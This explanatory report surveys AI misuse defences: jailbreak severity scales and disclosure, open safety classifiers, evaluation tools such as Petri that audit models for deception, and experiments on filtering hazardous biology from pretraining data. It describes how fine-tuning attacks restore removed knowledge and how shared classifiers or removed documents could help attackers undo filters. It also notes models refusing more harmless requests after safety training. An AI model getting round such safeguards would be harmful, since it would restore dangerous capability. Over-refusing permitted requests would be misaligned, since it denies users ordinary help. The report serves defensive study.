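The agencies want companies to compare activity across model developers, cloud platforms and resellers. The Forum can do part of this, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft run large clouds as well as building models. But the resellers and the maker of Grok are outside it. The agencies published their advisory, so it reached everyone at once. It names the laboratories and lists signs to watch for, such as new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. The laboratories can read that list too, and will presumably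 increase use of new accounts more slowly to avoid detection.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

Security teams use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, to help decide which to fix first. Jailbreaks had no equivalent until 2026, when Anthropic published a draft scale for those that help with cyberattacks. Anthropic worked on the draft with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its models.

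The scale for rating jailbreaks runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. SecurityBrief UK lists its four measures: how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker could get from public tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that gets a model to repeat a command from a textbook would score low. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS in November.

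A common scale might also settle some arguments between labs and outside researchers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting a jailbreak. Gleave runs FAR.AI and knows people at many labs, but finds that the labs dispute how severe a flaw is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't promise to act. A researcher who reports a flaw to one lab also can't be sure that the others will hear of it.

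### Openly released safety classifiers

Meta released Llama Guard, one of the first safety classifiers built on a large language model, in December 2023. When it labels a text unsafe, it also names the category of harm, from a set that Meta fixed when it trained the model on labelled examples. Later versions cover more categories, and Llama Guard 4, released in April 2025, also reads images. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, released in September 2025, adds the label "controversial", which lets each service choose whether to block borderline messages.

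OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (October 2025) presents two open-weight classifiers that have no fixed list of harms. The operator writes a policy in ordinary language, with its own definitions and thresholds, and the software puts it before each text to be judged. The classifier then reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. In one packaged version, which Mozilla.ai documents in *gpt-oss-safeguard*, it finishes with the word "violation" or "safe". To change the rules, the operator edits the policy instead of training a new model.

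Small organisations can afford to run gpt-oss-safeguard. The larger version fits on a single H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, and the smaller one is faster. The licence lets anyone use and modify both. But reasoning takes time, and Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI admits classifiers trained on large sets of labelled examples still do better on complex tasks. Models like gpt-oss-safeguard are most useful when a threat is too recent for anyone to have collected those examples.

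OpenAI released the classifiers with Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST), a non-profit that launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. ROOST (2025) names Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among its founding partners. They and others put in more than $27 million, according to Bloomberg's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025). The money funds free tools that online platforms can use to find, review and report child sexual abuse material, among other things. This is a practical answer to free riding, since a few rich companies and foundations cover the cost for small platforms.

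ROOST began with problems on online platforms, and its partnership with the Canadian research institute Mila starts with the safety of young people. It has done much less on the risks the Forum deals with, such as biological weapons. In *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency*, ROOST welcomes gpt-oss-safeguard as a shared resource that nobody can withdraw. This protects platforms that depend on the classifier, but it also means OpenAI can't recall it if someone finds a serious flaw.

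### The classifier, the policy and the examples

A working classifier needs a trained model, a policy that defines what counts as harmful, and labelled examples that show how to apply the policy in hard cases. A company can share any of these without the others.

If a policy prohibits help with making a virus more contagious, someone still has to decide whether that covers a question about why one strain spreads faster than another. A virologist can decide this, but a start-up with four programmers probably has no one who can. The labelled examples record many such decisions.

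OpenAI released the trained gpt-oss-safeguard model and left each operator to write the policy it applies. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which OpenAI prepared with ROOST, helps with the writing, but operators still need their own knowledge of subjects such as virology. Anthropic, by contrast, published a detailed list of the harms that the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 do and don't target, but kept the classifiers in its own service. A small company could rewrite that list as a policy for OpenAI's classifier and get a rough imitation of Anthropic's safeguard, but it would need labelled examples to find out how often the imitation was wrong.

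The examples on the most dangerous subjects are also the riskiest to publish, because an attacker could use a set of well-chosen questions about a pathogen, sorted by how dangerous the answers are, as a guide. The Frontier Model Forum says it wants to distribute some tools and resources that are too sensitive for public release. If it shares them beyond its members, smaller labs could get the sensitive material that open classifiers leave out.

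Keeping the policy separate from the model has a security advantage. Anyone can download gpt-oss-safeguard and test prompts on it for weeks, but an attacker who doesn't know a service's policy can't be sure that a prompt that gets past their own copy will also get past the service's.

### Test software and comparable results

UK AISI released Inspect, a free program for testing language models, in May 2024. A tester defines a task in three parts: a set of questions or problems, a procedure for the model to follow (such as answering immediately or using software tools first) and a rule for scoring the result. The tester can then run the same task on any model they have access to. A companion library, Inspect Evals, contains more than a hundred ready-made tests. METR had its own testing software, Vivaria, but started moving to Inspect, which is evidence that other testing organisations are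 adopting it.

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool it built on Inspect. Petri automates audits in which a person talks to a model at length to see whether it misbehaves. A researcher describes a situation in a sentence or two. One model, the auditor, generates the details and simulates the user and any software tools. Another model then scores the conversation for deception and other faults. Anthropic's first trial used 111 such descriptions on 14 models, and UK AISI used an early version in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Bloom, which Anthropic released two months after Petri, starts from a single behaviour, such as flattery, and generates many situations to measure how often it occurs.

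Shared software makes a test easier to repeat, but developers still choose which tests to report. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018. Developers and others had used only 12 of them on the leading models by March 2024, and nothing ensured that two companies picked the same ones.

Results can differ widely even on the same test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. The chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 51% of the time with the first model and 95% with the second. A developer that reported the single-attempt figure could therefore make its model look far safer than a rival's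 model with a reported figure for 50 attempts, even if both developers used the same questions and software.

Other settings also affect whether results can be compared. Testers may have access to a model with its safety classifiers on or off. Petri's scores depend on which model acts as the judge, and its auditor holds a new conversation every time. When MLCommons, an industry consortium, released a draft of its jailbreak benchmark, it acknowledged the problem and left better comparability between systems for the full version.

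The most comparable figures come from organisations that run every model themselves under the same conditions, as FAR.AI and Gray Swan do. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced another such comparison in December, combining four public tests with one of the company's own. The comparison also gives credit for answering harmless questions, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Gray Swan keeps its questions private to avoid contamination, but this prevents other researchers from checking their quality.

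### The precedent of child-abuse images

Online platforms have successfully shared a defence against child sexual abuse images for more than 15 years. In 2009 Microsoft and Hany Farid, a computer scientist then at Dartmouth College, developed PhotoDNA, which recognises known images of this kind. The program shrinks an image, removes the colour, divides it into a grid and measures how the brightness changes within each square. These numbers form a fingerprint that hardly changes if someone resizes the image or alters it slightly. A platform computes the fingerprint of each new upload and compares it with a list of fingerprints from confirmed images.

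Four conditions helped companies share fingerprints of child sexual abuse images. First, the companies agreed on the target, because these images are illegal almost everywhere and have no legitimate use on a social network. Second, US law requires a platform that finds such an image to report it, although it doesn't require the platform to look. Third, a trusted organization, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, receives the reports and gives companies fingerprints to match against. It received more than 36 million reports in 2023. Fourth, a company could use the fingerprints without handling the images, which would be illegal to collect. The fingerprints can still reveal something about the images. In 2021 the researcher Anish Athalye trained a neural network to turn PhotoDNA fingerprints back into blurry thumbnails.

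AI companies only partly agree on what their models should refuse to do. Almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should refuse to design a nerve agent. Cybersecurity is harder, because a thief and a program's owner might send identical requests to find a flaw in the program.

No law obliges AI companies to tell each other about attacks, but some laws require reports to governments. California's SB 53, for example, has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state since January 2026. The Frontier Model Forum wants to keep such duties separate from voluntary sharing, because companies would share less if a shared report could trigger an obligation to a regulator. The fingerprint system combined mandatory reporting with voluntary sharing without driving companies away, but it isn't quite comparable, because a platform that reports an illegal image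 is reporting someone else's crime, while a lab that reports a jailbreak is admitting a fault in its own product.

The Forum's six members trust it to hold their reports. Competitors outside it have less reason to, and the public can't see what it holds. A government institute could hold reports for more companies if they believed that regulators would not use the reports against them.

The biggest difficulty is fingerprinting jailbreaks, because users can reword a prompt freely and still get the answer they want. Fingerprints work for abusive images because the people sharing them want the images to stay recognisable. Companies could instead compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and change little when the wording does. But embeddings reveal far more about the original than image fingerprints do. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University recovered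 92% of short passages word for word from their embeddings. A vaccine researcher's question might also have nearly the same embedding as a poisoner's.

Distillation fits the precedent better than jailbreaks do. American labs agree that they want to stop it, and a campaign that needs thousands of accounts has to reuse payment details and network addresses. Companies can compare hashes of these details, but the details also belong to real customers, so a false match could cut off someone who had done nothing wrong.

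## How filtering training data works, and what the experiments found

Data filtering is meant to stop a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge, whereas safety classifiers and threat reports protect models that already have it. Since 2025, several research groups have trained models from scratch to find out how much dangerous knowledge filtering keeps out, how much useful knowledge it also removes, and how easily someone can restore the dangerous knowledge.

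### Suppressing knowledge or keeping it out

Refusal training teaches a model not to answer certain requests, but whatever the model learned earlier about growing a virus stays in the weights. A jailbreak or further fine-tuning may recover that knowledge.

*Unlearning* methods go further and try to erase a subject from a finished model. A common one, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), trains the model so that hazardous text produces a random pattern of internal activity while other text produces the usual one. A related method, *circuit breaking*, also scrambles how the model processes hazardous text. Models treated in these ways score badly on hazardous questions, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier researchers could consistently restore the knowledge within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one adjustment of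 the weights after a batch of examples. The paper quotes a 2023 explanation that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

If filtering succeeds, the model never learns the hazardous material, so an attacker has to teach it the subject, which takes suitable documents and computing time. Researchers therefore measure tamper resistance by fine-tuning a filtered model on hazardous text and recording how much it needs to match an unfiltered one. Filtering affects only what is in the weights, so a filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt.

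### A two-stage filter, step by step

A pretraining set can contain hundreds of millions of documents, and running a large language model on all of them would be very expensive. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* instead checks every document with a test that takes little compute, then runs a better test on the few that look suspicious.

The first stage is a simple program that flags any document containing at least two terms from a list. To make the list, the researchers took 15,231 papers on potentially hazardous biology and had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extract scientific terms that rarely occur in ordinary text. The same model then checked whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk, and the researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "Filoviruses", the family that includes Ebola, and broader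 terms such as "bioinformatics".

On a labelled test set, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Over a third of the test set was hazardous. Such documents are much rarer among ordinary web pages, so a far higher proportion of the pages flagged there would be false alarms.

In the second stage, a classifier scores the flagged documents. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT-Large, a small language model designed to analyse text rather than write it, and trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the hazardous examples were scientific papers, so the researchers also had a language model rewrite some as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same material in other kinds of text. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the filter discards documents above a threshold, which the researchers set very strictly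 at 0.0105. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed less than 1% of the main training set.

In the last step, the researchers replaced the hazardous documents with others that the term list had flagged but the classifier had approved. These come largely from the same fields, so the model still trains on plenty of biology. If a developer only deleted the hazardous documents, the model would train on less science overall and might get worse at harmless biology.

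### An invented example

Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 documents, of which 1% are hazardous. The term list flags 95% of the hazardous documents and 10% of the harmless ones. The classifier then removes 90% of the hazardous documents it receives and 5% of the harmless ones.

| | Hazardous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents at the start | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by the term list | 9,500 | 99,000 | 108,500 |
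| Removed by the classifier | 8,550 | 4,950 | 13,500 |
| Left in the training data | 1,450 | 985,050 | 986,500 |

The filter misses 1,450 hazardous documents. The term list fails to flag 500 of them, and the classifier approves the other 950. The classifier wrongly removes only 5% of the harmless documents it reads, but more than a third of the documents the filter removes are harmless because harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by more than ten to one among those flagged.

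The term list alone would leave only 500 hazardous documents in the data, but would remove 99,000 harmless ones. The classifier alone, with the same error rates, would leave 1,000 hazardous documents and remove 49,500 harmless ones. It would also have to process about nine times as much text.

The developer can also lower the classifier's threshold. If the classifier then removes 98% of the hazardous documents it screens and 15% of the harmless ones, the number of hazardous documents missed falls from 1,450 to 690, while the number of harmless documents lost triples to 14,850. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a model can learn from a few hundred documents and how much the lost material matters to its legitimate users.

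### Filtering biology out of a 6.9-billion-parameter model

For *Deep Ignorance*, which appeared in August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), UK AISI and the University of Oxford trained a set of 6.9-billion-parameter models. Each model processed 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The first 500 billion came from general web text. The last 50 billion, processed in a phase called *annealing*, came from a mixture with more scientific papers and sample questions and answers.

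One model used unfiltered data as a baseline. Another used a "strong" filter, which relied on the term list alone and discarded every document it flagged, removing 8.42% of documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. A "weak" filter did the same in the first phase but added the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. The researchers also tried using the term list and classifier together in both phases. This version required the most computation, but it added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training, including what was used to build the filter. The weak filter added 0.61%.

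The researchers tested the models in two ways on WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons. In the first, the prompt contained the question and all four answers. In the second, the prompt contained only the question, and the researchers checked which of the four answers the model rated as the most likely continuation. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

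| Filter | Hazard questions, choices shown | Hazard questions, choices hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong (term list only) | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak (classifier added in annealing) | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models did little or no better than guessing when the choices were hidden, but kept about half of the baseline's advantage over guessing when the choices were shown. They showed no clear loss on the general tests, which cover academic subjects, common sense and reading. The weak filter's average was higher, but most of the gain came from a single reading test, so it shouldn't be taken as a benefit of filtering.

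Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. It did slightly better when the answer choices were shown and slightly worse when they were hidden. Filtering held up better when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning each one on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology. They went through the papers twice, which took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end, and their resistance lasted more than ten times as long as that of the safeguards added after training.

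The effect of filtering also survived harmless fine-tuning. When the researchers trained the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' hazard scores didn't change. A company that adapts an open-weight model to its own documents could therefore disable a safeguard like circuit breaking without meaning to.

Circuit breaking worked better than filtering against one attack, in which the researchers manipulated the model's internal activity and showed it the answer choices. The two methods work at different stages, so a developer can use both, and the combination gave the best protection across the attacks. The researchers also mixed false information about biological threats into the annealing data, hoping to make the truth harder to relearn, but this often raised the filtered models' hazard scores. They suspect that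 even false biology made the models better at guessing from the style of the questions.

Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier tests but not much for a determined attacker. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and a longer one would cost little more. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the greater obstacle, and note that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. But that figure includes the test questions, which an attacker wouldn't need, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database. Finding good data would be harder for material that isn't in published papers.

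### What a multiple-choice test can show

WMDP-Bio is a *proxy* because its questions test knowledge that is close to what a weapon-maker would need but harmless enough to publish. One question is about which type of viral vector can carry genes into both dividing and non-dividing cells. If two models are trained the same way except that one's data is filtered, and that model scores much lower on such questions, the filter has probably kept it from learning some facts.

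Even this conclusion requires care, because a model can often pick the right answer without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. Three other language models saw only the answer choices, without the questions, and all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions. The table's multiple-choice scores exclude those questions. Hiding the choices is a further check, and it may explain why the filtered models appeared to know less on that version of the test.

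A low score doesn't establish that a model is safe, because the questions don't directly test the planning, practical laboratory skill and troubleshooting that making a weapon also involves. The baseline model was also weak. The researchers stopped training it once it reached 50% on the full public test, so the results don't show how much a far more capable model could work out from the harmless biology it had read.

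Conversely, a model could answer the test questions correctly and still be unable to help anyone misuse the facts they cover. Developers therefore need other evidence, such as trials in which people attempt realistic tasks with a model's help, before they can say how much a filter reduces the actual risk.

### Anthropic's filtering experiment

Anthropic published its own experiment in the same month, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to remove information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They first compared six kinds of classifier, from a search for dangerous names to Claude 3.5 Sonnet given a written definition of harm.

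Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on sample documents, with an F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines the share of hazardous documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are hazardous, and a perfect classifier scores 1. But running such a large model over a full training set would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94, so the team used that.

They then trained pairs of models from scratch on the same number of documents, one model on filtered data and the other on unfiltered data. Filtering reduced accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the unfiltered model's 8.7-point lead over guessing. The team found no significant drop in performance on harmless chemistry and biology, general knowledge, prose or code. The effect on mathematics varied with the filter's threshold.

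By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the advantage over guessing and the weak one 50%. These figures don't show which team's filter is better, because the teams used different questions, targets and models. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien welcomed the similarity of the results. The agreement is useful evidence that filtering has an effect, but it doesn't cover tamper resistance, which Anthropic's team left for future work.

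Anthropic's experiment also complicates the case for two stages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked what the smaller classifier had flagged, but the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazard questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The team had tested the classifiers on documents written by a language model, and suspects that real web pages were too different for the results to carry over. A developer can't judge a filter by its classifier's accuracy alone and has to train a model on the filtered data to test what the model learned.

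Other large developers also filter pretraining data for harmful content, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. But in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the developers had explained precisely in their public statements what their filters removed or how they had checked that the filters worked.

### Filtering for behaviour

The biology filters target facts, while *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on how a model behaves, including whether it produces abusive text or agrees to help with fraud. The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and changed its training data in several ways.

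They trained a classifier on 10,000 examples labelled by GPT-4 and used it to filter 600 billion tokens. They had a language model rewrite much of the harmful text with an explanation of its context, which produced another 100 billion tokens. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. They turned other harmful pages into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and gives its reasons. They also put a warning tag next to the harmful passages that remained. When the model writes an answer, a separate procedure can steer it away from continuations that are likely to lead to the tag.

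Together these measures cut the success rate of attacks on the model from 38.8% to 8.4%. The model performed about as well as before on standard tests but refused somewhat more harmless requests. The experiment is evidence for the combined measures, not for the filter alone. Someone who downloads the model can leave out the procedure that uses the warning tag.

O'Brien and colleagues later tested versions of these models and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. A prompt containing several examples of harmful answers could also make the filtered models produce harmful answers. Maini and colleagues had themselves found that filtering sometimes made a model easier to attack after safety training, and suggested that a model may need to have seen harmful behaviour in order to avoid it.

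*Deep Ignorance* offers a way to reconcile the results. Precise scientific facts appear in a small part of the training data, so removing that part can keep a model from learning them. But a model can pick up rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, from many ordinary documents, because neither requires rare facts. This is still a hypothesis, though it fits the experiments so far. It suggests that a developer should filter out knowledge such as how to enhance a virus, and rely mainly on other kinds of training to shape behaviour.

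### Filtering parts of a document

All these filters keep or remove whole documents. An article on farming might contain one paragraph about a dangerous pathogen, and the developer must either keep the paragraph or discard the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They point out that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from occasional French sentences in otherwise English pages, so short passages can matter.

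The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters, which was too small for a meaningful test of dangerous abilities. The researchers instead removed medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related field. In one version, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. In the other, the researchers replaced each medical token with a neutral marker, so the model never saw it.

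To label the tokens, Rathi and Radford used an interpretability tool that picks out patterns in another model's internal activity, including patterns linked to health and medicine. They then trained a small classifier on these labels and ran it over the whole training set. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a word, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program.

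Removing tokens had a much larger effect than removing documents. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They performed slightly worse in biology, and the researchers noticed no loss in other subjects.

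Filtering could make a model harder to control, because the model might not recognise a dangerous question about a subject missing from its training data. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their largest models to refuse health questions. The token-filtered model refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar from unfamiliar text, which is enough to refuse every question on a subject. But the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so the method may not suit a developer who wants to allow some questions on a subject and refuse others.

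Token filtering also depends heavily on accurate labels. When the researchers added errors to the labels, the first few weakened the filtering most. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then needs more training to recover the useful knowledge it lost.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another response to imperfect labels is to let the model learn the hazardous material but confine it to weights the developer can remove. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a small part of the model's weights. Text labelled hazardous adjusts only the reserved weights. The training program switches those weights off for clearly harmless text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text without a clear label can adjust all the weights. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

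This method has an advantage over filtering when some hazardous text is missed. A model trained on filtered data learns from everything the filter missed, but once the reserved weights have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject mostly adjusts those weights too. The researchers tested this with a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In one run they left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it.

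Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. An attacker needed 92 million tokens of biology to restore it to the level of an unfiltered model, the same as for a strict filter that had also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental topics. After RMU, the attacker needed only 13 million. Shilov and colleagues' method took about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

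A developer may also want to sell a model with virology knowledge to a vaccine laboratory and one without it to the public. Filtering requires a separate training run for each version. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add a small removable module for each sensitive subject. They trained a model of 800 million parameters with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. A single run produced results close to those of five separately filtered models, with one-fifth of the training compute.

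When half of the training data had no labels, the modules did better than a filter. With the relevant module removed, the model was as good at the sensitive subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for the filtered models. But Roland and colleagues don't know whether later stages, such as training the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation, and they acknowledge that developers may not want the extra complexity.

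These methods have to start with pretraining, so they can't be used on a model that already exists. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) at the Shanghai AI Laboratory try to remove hazardous knowledge from a finished model. Their method is for *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many smaller networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. They add new experts, train the model to send hazardous subjects to them, and then delete those experts from the public version. A light round of RMU reduces the hazardous knowledge that remains.

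On Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the new experts reduced accuracy on WMDP-Bio by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a general knowledge test by less than 3 points. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the public version's accuracy on WMDP-Bio rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. When the best competing unlearning method was used instead, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

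The result is encouraging for developers, but it doesn't measure protection against an attacker very well. The method keeps the new experts attached during the developer's later training so that they can absorb hazardous knowledge, and deletes them afterwards. An attacker would start from the public version, which lacks those experts, and could train it on hazardous text.

### Larger models and the cost of relearning

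Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones people worry about, so it matters whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. Roland and colleagues found the same in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the filtered model, the further it fell behind an unfiltered one on the missing subject, while its other abilities stayed close. They suggest that a small model's skill with virology papers comes mostly from general knowledge of English, which filtering doesn't affect, while a larger model learns more from the virology itself and so loses more without it.

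The evidence on relearning is less consistent. Roland and colleagues fine-tuned models of every size on the same amount of sensitive text, about 500,000 tokens, and found that the larger filtered models recovered less of the missing ability. But Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found no such improvement with size when they filtered medicine from the training data. Their smallest model, with 113 million parameters, needed 130,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Their largest, with about 1 billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens.

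Glarou and Jaggi therefore add active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they take one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. This raised the amount of text needed to undo the protection in the largest model to 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as much as with filtering alone. The benefit grew with model size, and general performance changed little. But 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining data, and an attacker could easily collect that much text.

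These figures are far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting when the model could predict medical papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, which probably depends partly on learning the papers' vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer factual questions, which is closer to what an attacker wants. A claim that a filter withstands some number of tokens therefore means little unless the developer says what the model had to relearn.

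Nobody has published a comparable test on a model near the size of today's leading ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Larger training sets also leave more of those examples. The training set in *Deep Ignorance* had about 410 million documents in its first phase. At the error rates in the invented example, a set that size would contain almost 600,000 hazardous documents after filtering.

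## Whether one lab's filter can serve others

Building a data filter takes expert knowledge that most developers lack, so one good filter could save many labs the same work. OpenAI has already reused filters within the company. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered its open-weight model's training data with existing filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material. Giving a filter to other companies is harder because some parts of it would also help people who want to cause harm.

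### What a lab could share

The method, meaning a description of the steps and the code that runs them, is the least risky thing to share. It shows a recipient how to build a filter, though they still need labelled examples and experts to judge them. Someone intent on misuse would learn roughly how the filter makes decisions but would get no dangerous material. Rathi and Radford published the code for their token-level filter at little risk, because the filter removes ordinary medical knowledge.

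A trained classifier is more useful because it already incorporates the experts' judgements. It also takes little compute to run: the complete filtering run by O'Brien and colleagues took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips. But someone could use the same classifier to collect hazardous documents from the web, then use them to restore a filtered model's knowledge. An honest recipient would still have to test the classifier on its own data. O'Brien and colleagues built theirs for English web pages, so a lab that trains largely on Chinese text could not rely on it.

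A lab could also share its term list or the documents it removed. A list is easy to inspect, and a recipient can delete any term it considers harmless. A misuser could learn from the list which subjects worried the experts, but those subjects may not be very secret. The list in *Deep Ignorance*, for example, includes "microcephaly" and "inactivated vaccine". The removed documents are far more sensitive. Another lab could train its own classifier on them, but an attacker could use them to teach a filtered model what the filter had removed.

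Finally, a lab could share a dataset it has already filtered. The recipient would need no classifier, experts or computing time for filtering. This would suit universities and small developers better than large companies, which regard their own choice of training data as a competitive advantage. The only hazardous documents left in the dataset would be those the filter missed. But if the unfiltered original is also public, anyone can compare the two versions to identify the removed documents.

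### What developers have disclosed

O'Brien and colleagues released their filtering code, their training mixtures and 18 models. They also released up to 101 saved versions from different points in a model's training, according to *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, EleutherAI's documentation for the baseline model. Researchers who can't afford pretraining can use these versions to study how filtering changes what a model learns. The team did its pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000.

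The team withheld what it calls "our dataset of filtered pretraining data". The phrase could mean the documents the team removed or the ones it kept, but the original web text is public, so publishing either set would reveal the other. The list of released models doesn't include the trained classifier, and the paper prints only a random sample of 100 of the 6,178 terms.

An earlier decision to withhold material had already led to duplicated work. WMDP's developers, whose hazard test was used in the experiment, let researchers apply for access to their collection of hazardous papers but didn't share their term list, so O'Brien and colleagues made a new one.

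The team could be fairly open because its filter targeted proxy knowledge that is not itself dangerous. A company that filters out real weapons information would have reason to publish less, but companies have withheld far more than this justifies. In 2025 they didn't even disclose how much data they had removed. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a co-author of the paper, told Fortune that companies avoid discussing pretraining because of competition and possible copyright claims. Neither reason concerns biological weapons, and an antitrust exemption wouldn't remove either.

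Moonshot AI disclosed more about its filter's effect in October 2026. For its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company removed security-related material but kept general coding tasks. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5%. Filtering therefore doubled the model's failure rate, but the filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

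The effect may have been limited because the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with more training after pretraining. The model had therefore already learned from whatever security material was in Kimi K3's pretraining data. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, welcomes the comparison as a rare one but notes that Moonshot gave no information about its training data and that outsiders can't check the test. Another lab can learn from the announcement roughly what late filtering achieved, but not how to do it.

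### Looking up what the filter removed

Some safety researchers doubt that filters are worth sharing at all. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, explained in 2026 why the company didn't think filtering was the right defence against chemical and biological weapons. He accepted that filtering has an unusual advantage, because an attacker gains little by jailbreaking a model or stealing its weights if the model knows little about the dangerous subject. But when Anthropic filtered out only material directly related to these weapons, its models' abilities changed relatively little.

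Broader filtering had mixed results. Wei thought a filter broad enough to work would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that models would become much less useful to scientists. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models do more of their own research with tools. Anthropic prefers its Constitutional Classifiers, which it can update when a new jailbreak appears.

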